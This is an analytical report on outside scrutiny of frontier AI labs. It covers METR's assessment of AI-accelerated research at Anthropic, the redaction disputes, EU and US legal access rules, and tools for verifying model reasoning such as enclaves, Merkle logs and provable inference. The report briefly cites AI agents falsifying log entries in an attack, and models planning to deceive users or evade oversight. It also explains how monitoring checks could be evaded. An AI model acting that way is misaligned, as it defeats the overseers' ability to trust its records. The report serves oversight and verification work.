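One useful record was the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. If a lab's staff use a model that the lab never releases, someone who follows only product launches would miss that advance, even though the model may have spent months helping to build its successor. With the internal date, METR could place such a model on the same timeline as the public ones.

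METR's main benchmark measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress is 1.9 times as fast. METR compared the trend since October 2025 with the earlier trend in several ways.

| Estimate | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
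| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | around 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include or its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate is lower when all developers' models are included, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

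The overall judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. Most but not all of the METR team accepted the figure of about two. The judgment also drew on evidence other than benchmarks, much of which is not public.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to 1.2 without AI. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. But one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest cause, and METR thought factors other than AI had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

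One researcher said in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. In informal Slack polls, employees reported on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure is right, a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish, and many of the extra experiments may fail.

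### Anthropic's private estimate

Access to internal documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

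METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was arguably true, but it set a firm upper limit where the private version left considerable uncertainty. An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this difference.

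The difference matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, and METR says it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

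METR had also criticized Anthropic when METR had much less access. In May METR (2026) reviewed the same section of the February Risk Report, using the report and some non-public material. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

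The May review suggests that not every kind of scrutiny needs deep access. An expert can find a weak argument or a miscounted answer in documents the lab chooses to share. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what changed as Anthropic revised its report. The investigators at OpenAI published no such record of the changes they made after each round of the company's feedback. But the lighter review could not replace Anthropic's survey with a broad set of internal measurements, which METR had by the autumn.

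### What Anthropic removed

METR's November assessment begins with a summary of the redactions. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, whereas its October announcement allowed redactions only in predefined categories. The rules may differ because the project started earlier, or the categories may be so broad that the rules differ little in practice. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions".

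Readers know this because METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table gives readers a much better idea of where the gaps are than the general statement that opened METR's earlier report on four companies. But the table cannot always show what kind of evidence is missing, because METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

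The missing evidence greatly limits how far readers can check the main finding. The benchmark estimates alone could support the view that progress has barely accelerated, by a factor of 1.1, or that its pace has nearly tripled. METR settled on a factor of about two partly because of evidence it cannot show, and it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

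METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure how to combine it. This makes METR's estimate harder to trust, because a different team of honest experts might have reached a different one from the same records. Another evaluator with the same access could test this without publishing any secrets, but it would need comparable methods. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare.

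Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is partly a safety argument. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei had called on the industry to slow down while METR was still at work. Withholding information that could speed up competitors is consistent with believing that AI is advancing too fast. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to withhold it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the redactions on both grounds and accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

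The safety argument is probably right about some of the material. If a particular way of using AI saves Anthropic months of work, a description of it is both the best evidence of acceleration and a guide for competitors. One of Reuters' sources said of evaluations in general that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the removed material was of this kind, because Anthropic decided what to remove and nobody without a stake in the outcome reviewed its decisions.

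The overlap is likely to be smaller for most questions about raw reasoning. An evaluator can report that a model planned to deceive its users, and quote the plan, without explaining how the lab trained it. OpenAI's limit of thirty quoted passages inconvenienced readers, but they still got a detailed account of what the agents did. Anthropic would have a stronger case for redaction if an evaluator studied whether training had made the reasoning less honest, because the evidence would include details of the training.

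### The request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information (White, 2026). White wrote that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

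White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Its agreement gives the conclusions some support, since Anthropic has seen the hidden evidence. But it doesn't replace an outside check, because a company about to sell shares may want investors to believe that its models are improving quickly.

The reason for the redactions is less convincing as a reason to refuse the committee. A parliamentary committee does not develop AI models, so the material could help a competitor only if someone leaked it. Anthropic could have offered to let a few members or expert advisers read the evidence in a secure room, but White proposed no alternative in the letter. The Digital Services Act requires a company that objects to a researcher's request to propose one. The FTC's 2019 order for Facebook goes further by barring the assessor from withholding trade secrets from the agency.

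## What laws and voluntary accords require labs to show

METR works inside Anthropic because the company invited it. When a parliamentary committee asked for the evidence behind METR's findings, Anthropic declined to provide it. A law could make such access mandatory. Its value to evaluators would depend on whether it covers raw reasoning, who can demand access, how it protects trade secrets, and what happens to a lab that refuses. The most explicit promise to show raw reasoning to outsiders is in a European code of practice, which labs may decline to sign. The strongest legal powers are worded more broadly, and only regulators can use them.

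### The European Commission's power to demand access

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, mainly through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can start by asking in writing for the documents a company must keep and "any additional information" needed to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means.

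Neither article mentions reasoning, but the detailed rules are broad enough to include it. In July 2026 the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which states that access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". A lab whose own staff can read raw reasoning would have little ground to deny the Commission the same access. The Commission can also ask to change a model's internal state while the model is running, which might allow experiments like the one in which Apollo Research and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning.

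The Commission may order the lab to stop logging what the evaluators do. This would prevent the lab from learning which behaviors they were testing, but it would also remove a way to detect the use of stolen credentials. The attacker who stole METR's API key used it for three weeks before anyone noticed. Without those logs, the Commission would have to watch for such misuse itself.

The Act protects trade secrets mainly by restricting what readers can do with them. Article 78, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets and source code. Unlike the Digital Services Act, Article 92 has no clause that lets a company offer different data instead.

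The rules on experts could exclude some of the people best qualified to read raw reasoning. In judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. Many people with experience reading raw reasoning gained it through such contracts. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert under the regulation, so how many are excluded will depend largely on how strictly the Commission applies it.

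If the Commission brings a case, the regulation also lets one company's representatives see another company's secrets. Suppose the evidence against OpenAI included transcripts from Anthropic. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts working for OpenAI could normally read them in full, perhaps only at the Commission's offices, while OpenAI received redacted copies. These readers could not be OpenAI employees, and they would have to report joining OpenAI or a competitor within three years of the investigation. An access scheme for evaluators could borrow this rule, since labs worry that evaluators will take their secrets to a rival.

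Under Article 101, a lab that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab that gives incomplete information in response to a request, even through negligence, risks the same fine. Such a rule could punish errors like Facebook's accidental omission of half its US users from a research dataset. In urgent cases, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

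These powers are much stronger than those any evaluator has under a private contract, but METR or a university cannot invoke them. They also require a regulator with enough skilled staff. When the Commission published its code of practice in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They noted that the UK AI Security Institute had recruited leading specialists by hiring faster and paying more.

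### Chains of thought in the EU's Code of Practice

Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, applies to the most advanced models and mentions chains of thought several times.

Once a model is on the market, a signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and, "if available", to that version's "chains-of-thought". It must also give them equivalent access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory can provide this access through an API or on its own premises. It does not have to provide access to a model that it can show is about as safe as an earlier one.

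The word "available" more naturally means that a lab has nothing to hand over if its model doesn't write out any reasoning. A lab might argue that only its summaries are "available", but that reading is strained because the same measure elsewhere refers to "hidden chains-of-thought" as something outsiders cannot see. The Code does not define a chain of thought, though, and one sentence excluding summaries would have prevented the argument.

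The clause also covers only versions on the market, so it would not have given anyone access to the unreleased research model that drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Signatories to the Code must normally also have outside evaluators test a model before release. The evaluators should receive chains of thought "as appropriate" and enough time to do their work. Under the Code, 20 business days is suitable for most tests. A signatory can release the model without outside testing if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators. To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, proper information security and, if they will see commercial secrets, an agreement to protect them.

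On paper, the Code gives evaluators more independence than many now have. An independent evaluator must not depend on the lab financially or operationally, which could exclude a firm like Accenture if Anthropic's payments made up enough of its income. After release, a lab's disclosure procedure may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's published contract excerpts require its written approval for publication. But the Code's time limit does not determine which passages of raw reasoning an evaluator may quote, and a lab could still try to restrict quotations through the confidentiality agreement.

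Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a lab from sending only its best examples, but if a model behaved deceptively in 5% of runs, five samples would miss the behavior about 77% of the time. With 60 samples, the chance of missing it would fall below 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The Code does not state that the samples must include the model's reasoning.

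The Code lists a less legible chain of thought as an example of a change that labs should report. A drop in monitorability like the one OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra seems close to this example. The AI Office could use such a report to decide when to ask for the reasoning itself.

The Code has no fines of its own. A signatory that refused evaluators access would probably find it harder to show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

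### Three levels of "appropriate" access

The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A lab and an evaluator could easily disagree about what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a level of access for each of those three standards.

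| Level | Access to the model | Information from the lab | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Best practice | answers, raw reasoning, versions from during training, versions with fewer safeguards | system prompt, topics excluded from training data, brief statements about the lab's own tests | at least 20 business days |
| 2. State of the art | adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks each token, and the probability of each token | adds the methods behind the lab's tests | at least 20 business days |
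| 3. More innovative | adds activations and the signals used to train the model | adds full internal test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of training data | more than 20 business days |

Raw reasoning is part of the lowest level, which Charnock and colleagues consider the minimum under the Code. They argue that signatories already have to provide it after release, and that the security risks and costs are probably similar before release. Their argument is persuasive for most secrets, but transcripts from unreleased models are more sensitive.

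The time evaluators get matters as much as the type of access. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even if a lab shared all of a model's reasoning, evaluators could have too little time to study it.

To prevent leaks, the paper recommends measures that other industries use:

- temporary accounts that expire automatically;
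- access only to the files that each evaluator's role requires;
- a record of who opened which files;
- on-site reading rooms, with escorts and background checks where necessary.

Each measure addresses a particular risk. For example, an expiring account would limit what someone could do with a stolen key, and a reading room would make it hard to collect enough reasoning for distillation. At level 2, an evaluator may also be able to work out some details of a model's size and design from its token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards could probably manage this risk and that labs could offer level 2 now. They base this on experience in other industries rather than a trial with AI labs.

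They also acknowledge that they relied on public information about current access and that others may interpret the Code differently. The Code's definition of best practice depends on what AI providers accept among themselves, so the standard could fall if they all became more secretive. The explicit clause on chains of thought gives raw reasoning some protection from this, at least after release.

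### Published summaries in California and New York

US state laws rely more on documents that labs write about themselves. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), both require large developers to publish reports on their models and a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers must also send state officials risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

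Neither law gives evaluators a way to demand raw reasoning. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 requires a lab to summarize its risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part, but allows the lab to redact trade secrets from what it publishes. A reader could therefore learn that an evaluator had tested a model, but not whether the evaluator had read the model's reasoning. Supporters of mandatory audits wanted them in both laws, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither law kept the provision.

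Both states can fine a lab up to $1 million for a first violation of their laws' reporting rules, and New York can impose up to $3 million for later ones. A lab that refuses to show an evaluator its transcripts does not break those rules.

### The Illinois audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting January 1, 2028.

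The auditor must have access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The law doesn't mention reasoning, so an auditor would have to show why access to it was necessary. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework. If the developer promises in its framework that staff monitor raw reasoning for signs of sabotage, the auditor can argue that testing this promise requires reading some of that reasoning. A developer that promises only "appropriate monitoring" can more easily offer a description of its procedures instead. PwC's audits of Facebook had a similar weakness, because Facebook's managers chose the criteria.

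The audit also covers the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which may give the auditor another way to see the reasoning. If a lab states that its models almost never try to evade oversight, an auditor could reasonably ask for a random sample of transcripts to check the claim.

The developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and by restricting notes, copying and the removal of files. Much of this resembles the rules at a census research data center. These restrictions would suit raw reasoning well, except for a complete ban on notes, which would stop the auditor from recording exact wording.

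The law's independence rules are fairly weak. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor without needing a regulator's approval, and the law doesn't limit how many years the same firm can stay. The developer also makes the redactions. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and the report must list the kinds of information the auditor reviewed. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor saw raw reasoning.

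State officials receive the redacted report too. As DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the full version, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward. But the law exempts any unredacted report that the state holds from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. The FTC has a much clearer right to see the evidence under its 2019 order for Facebook.

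A developer that fails to have the required audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A lab with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so an auditor refused transcripts could not go to court under this law. She could record the refusal in her report, but the lab could try to redact it.

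The law also protects a developer's employees who assess safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities, and it bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. This protection does not seem to extend to outside auditors or embedded evaluators. An Anthropic employee who found an alarming plan in a model's reasoning would have a protected way to report it, but an embedded METR evaluator who found the same plan might have to rely on her contract.

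It is also unclear who will do the audits. The law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession it describes does not yet exist. An accounting firm knows how to test internal controls but may not recognize a model's private vocabulary, and a specialist evaluator who recognizes the vocabulary may lack experience with controls. The 2028 start date leaves some time to combine these skills.

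### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The first deadlines were set two months later. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

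Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for choosing auditors. The companies will therefore make their choice before anyone knows exactly what the auditors must check. If the standards require only that a lab have a procedure for monitoring its models, an auditor could approve the procedure without reading any transcripts. If they require evidence that the monitoring works, the auditor will probably need to compare what the monitors flagged with what the models wrote.

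The accord carries no penalties, though a company that misses the deadline or denies its auditor access may face criticism or lose favor with the administration. The FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive, since it once charged Facebook with misleading users about privacy, but it would have to bring a separate case. An auditor that a company hires voluntarily also has little leverage if the company refuses to show it something.

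It therefore matters who writes the auditors' standards. The labs know their systems best, but they could write rules they already meet. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would have the federal government license and oversee the labs' auditors. This could make it harder for a lab to pick a lenient auditor, though a government that wanted its companies to win a technological race might be lenient too. Firms that sell audits have a commercial interest in this debate, because demanding standards create more work for them and licensing could keep out competitors.

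The accord could eventually gain some legal force through Illinois law. The state can let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of its own rules, but only if that document requires audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Voluntary commitments do not seem to meet this condition, though binding federal standards developed from them might.

### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside labs

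In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for Congress to go further and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading labs. It would let the government block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

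METR has described pressure to stay on good terms with labs. Embedded evaluators would feel much less of it if they had a legal right to work inside the labs. To give them access to raw reasoning and the freedom to quote it, the law would also have to specify which records they can read and who settles disputes over redactions.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic already hosts METR, so a duty to admit evaluators would cost it less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. Fixed costs such as secure offices also weigh most heavily on smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also backed the Illinois law, as Malackowski and Malackowski note.

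But a rule is not bad just because a company it regulates supports it, and legislators can reduce the burden on small competitors. Illinois limits its audits to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's Code offers smaller companies simpler ways to comply. The charge would be more convincing if the law let each lab choose its own evaluators and redact their reports, because it would then approve terms Anthropic already accepts. A law that let a regulator read the full evidence and overrule redactions would take away a power Anthropic used against METR's November assessment.

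## Technical ways to check reasoning without taking it away

A regulator with the legal right to read a lab's transcripts would still have to keep them safe and check whether the lab had supplied them all. Several technical tools could help while the reasoning stays at the lab. Most are prototypes, and nobody seems to have tried them together on a frontier model's raw reasoning.

### Sending in a program

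An evaluator can send the lab a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, instead of copying transcripts. The lab runs it where the transcripts are stored and gives the evaluator only labels or totals. GPT-5.6 Sol did similar work for the investigators at OpenAI when it searched for 12 kinds of behavior, though the investigators could also read the passages behind its results.

Suppose a lab holds 100,000 transcripts, and in 100 of them the model plans to deceive its user. A classifier flags 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

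| | Plan to deceive | No such plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The evaluator receives a count of 1,089, almost 11 times the true number. Only about one flagged transcript in 12 contains a plan to deceive.

An evaluator that knows the classifier's error rates can correct the count:

estimated share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

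Here that gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 100 transcripts, which is correct. But when the behavior is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the false alarm rate is 1.1%, the classifier flags about 1,189 transcripts, and an evaluator who assumes 1% will estimate that 212 are deceptive. If it is 0.9%, the estimate is minus 12. To measure the false alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, the evaluator would have to check about 38,000 innocent transcripts by hand.

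The evaluator can read all 1,089 flagged transcripts, discard the false alarms and keep the 90 real cases, while leaving almost 99% of the transcripts unread. The ten missed cases are harder to find, since a random sample of 1,000 unflagged transcripts would include any of them only about 10% of the time. The evaluator could estimate the miss rate by planting its own deceptive transcripts, provided they resemble the real ones.

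Someone also has to read raw passages to learn what to look for. Nobody could have written a classifier for o3's use of "watchers" until people noticed the word. AISI's open-source tool Transect helps evaluators decide which parts of an agent's work to examine closely, and then check their interpretation against the transcript.

Even labels can carry text out of the lab. A malicious program that returns a yes-or-no label for each of 100,000 transcripts could use those 100,000 bits to encode about 12,500 characters of raw reasoning. If it returned only the total number of yes labels, it could leak at most 17 bits. The lab would therefore want to inspect the program and restrict its output, and could use differential privacy to add noise to totals. But a lab that inspects the program learns what the evaluator is looking for. It could train its next model to avoid the flagged phrases, or run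 a slightly different program and report that result.

### Hardware enclaves and attestation

A hardware enclave can reduce the need for this trust. It is a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the computer's owner cannot see what happens inside. Through remote attestation, the chip signs a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded. The statement identifies the software by its hash, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anyone alters it.

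Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how a lab and an auditor who distrust each other could use an enclave:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and its data.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement containing the key and the software's hash.
3. The lab and the auditor each check the statement. The lab then sends in its model and the auditor its tests, encrypted so that only this enclave can open them.
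4. The enclave runs the tests and releases one overall result.
5. It publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the data.

The auditor tests the model without getting a copy of it, and the lab can't prepare for the tests because it never sees them. Users can later get evidence that the model answering them is the one whose result was published. To check existing reasoning instead, the lab could load its transcripts into the enclave, and the auditor could load a classifier to examine them.

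The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, in Amazon's enclaves, which used ordinary processors instead of GPUs, the chips that normally run AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, so a 10,000-token chain of thought would take an hour and a half. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 on a GPU. (The paper's introduction puts the ratio at 21.7, but according to its detailed prices, that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The researchers also had to compress the model to fit it into memory, and it scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed. They expect enclaves with GPUs could cut the extra cost to about five times.

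OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot with such GPUs. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with staff from Anthropic and AISI to test a model on a biology dataset hosted by AISI. They used an open model in place of one of Anthropic's own, so the pilot tested the method without putting any of Anthropic's secrets at risk.

Hardware attestation is also used commercially. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, servers in Google's Private AI Compute service receive their working credentials only after passing an attestation check.

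*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting on verifying AI development, describes the main limits of enclaves. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it manages its keys. Current enclaves offer little protection against a sophisticated attacker with physical access, and a lab has physical access to its own machines. Enclaves are also typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) take up several terabytes. The size limit matters less for reading existing transcripts, because the enclave has to hold only the text and a smaller classifier.

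Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit in enclaves on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. This makes the result more credible but the secrets less safe, because an attacker needs to break only one enclave to read them.

An attestation also does not show whether the files are complete. If a lab loads 99,000 transcripts and leaves out the 1,000 most embarrassing, the enclave will produce a correctly signed result for the 99,000.

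### Tamper-evident logs

The lab can make later deletions detectable by committing to a hash of each transcript when it records the transcript. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a good modern hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. An outsider could still guess a very short text, hash the guess and compare the hashes. The lab can prevent this by adding random characters to each transcript before hashing it.

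Publishing a hash for every transcript would work but would be cumbersome. A Merkle tree combines them into one. Suppose the lab has four transcripts, A, B, C and D. It hashes each one, hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pairs together. If H is the hash function and hA is the hash of transcript A, then:

hAB = H(hA, hB)

hCD = H(hC, hD)

root = H(hAB, hCD)

The lab publishes the root and the number of transcripts, and nobody can read the transcripts from either. A month later, an evaluator asks for transcript C. The lab provides C, hD and hAB. The evaluator hashes C, combines the result with hD to get hCD, combines that with hAB, and compares the answer with the published root. If the lab has changed a word of C, the two will not match. The evaluator does not need to read A, B or D. Even with a million transcripts, the lab would need to supply only 20 hashes with the requested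 transcript.

An evaluator can use random requests to find out whether transcripts are missing. Suppose the lab can no longer produce a fraction f of the transcripts it logged. Each random request has a probability of 1 − f of missing the gap, so the probability that at least one of n requests exposes it is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the transcripts are missing, 300 requests will expose this with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The evaluator must choose the requests after the lab has published the root; otherwise, the lab could make sure to keep those transcripts.

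The method is much weaker when only a few transcripts are missing. If the lab deleted just the 100 deceptive transcripts out of 100,000, f would be 0.1%, and 300 requests would expose the deletion only about 26% of the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 requests to reach 95%. But if the evaluator's program already runs beside the transcripts, it can hash all 100,000, rebuild the tree and compare the root. This would reveal even one missing transcript without anyone having to read the transcripts.

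These checks all assume that the lab logged every transcript truthfully at the start. A lab could still answer every request correctly if it had never logged an embarrassing run, or if its agents had falsified entries, as in the Hugging Face attack.

An evaluator can partly test the assumption by sending the model some requests from accounts the lab doesn't recognize and later asking to see those transcripts in the tree. This works for a public service, but for a model that only the lab's staff can use, outsiders would need some other measure of how much work the lab's computers did. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that record a data center's power consumption. Such sensors give only a rough picture, but could reveal that chips were busy during a week in which the lab logged almost nothing. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) argues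 that checks on AI computing in general also need a way to account for undeclared work.

### Proving which model wrote the text

A lab could also rewrite a transcript before hashing it. A proof of inference (running a trained model) could expose some of these forgeries by showing that a particular model produced a particular text. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic built with outside cryptographers.

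The provider first publishes a commitment, much like a hash, to the model's weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that making the commitment takes about 39 minutes and that it then covers about 16 million requests. After the model replies, the provider repeats the computation on separate hardware and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights gave that reply without revealing the weights. Anyone with the commitment, the input and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

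Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one GPU handled about 110 tokens a second, and that each proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, though on different hardware.

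Proving a transcript still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as ordinary processing. Proving a random 1% of a lab's transcripts would therefore take almost as much GPU time as processing all of them once. Proving 0.1% would add less than 10%, so random checks seem more realistic than proving every transcript.

FlashProve cannot yet handle most raw reasoning. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens, whereas OpenAI says its models' reasoning can run to tens of thousands. In the main test, each proof checked only the first token after the prompt (孙, 2026, *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包*). The team also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in proving time, which is encouraging for checking whole transcripts. Anthropic warns that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly.

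A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve proves the output of a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that this output can differ from that of the version customers use, particularly over long texts or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. An honest lab might then be unable to prove that its transcript is real.

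Song, an independent researcher, proposes a proof system that works with the model as the lab runs it. Customers could also use it to check an answer that depends on hidden reasoning, because the proof covers that reasoning without revealing it. The lab commits to a record of the computation in a Merkle tree, and the proof checks randomly chosen parts of that record. The formula for the chance of detection is the same as for missing transcripts. By default, the proof checks 105 samples from each of three groups. If half of one group were bad, the chance of missing it in one attempt would be 0.5^105. Even a lab that made 2^64 attempts would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting a false proof accepted.

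The default setting tolerates bad computation or substituted words up to just under half of the total. That is enough to catch a provider that secretly answers with a cheaper model, but it protects safety evidence poorly. A lab could change the one sentence in which the model plans to deceive its user and still pass, and Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. Reducing the tolerance to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work, and one altered sentence in a long transcript would still be well below the limit. FlashProve's strict check of every token would suit this purpose better if it could handle longer texts.

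The first version of Song's system also doesn't cover reasoning summaries, because a second model writes them. A lab could commit to that model too, but the proof would show only which model wrote the summary, not whether the summary was accurate.

Someone with access to the model itself can use less expensive checks. One is to rerun the model on a logged input and compare the outputs, although small differences in how GPUs add numbers can change the result. *TOPLOC* instead uses compact hashes of the model's activations, and in its own tests it detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision. Song notes that such checks require the weights and the full text, which a customer never has. A regulator working on the lab's premises might have both.

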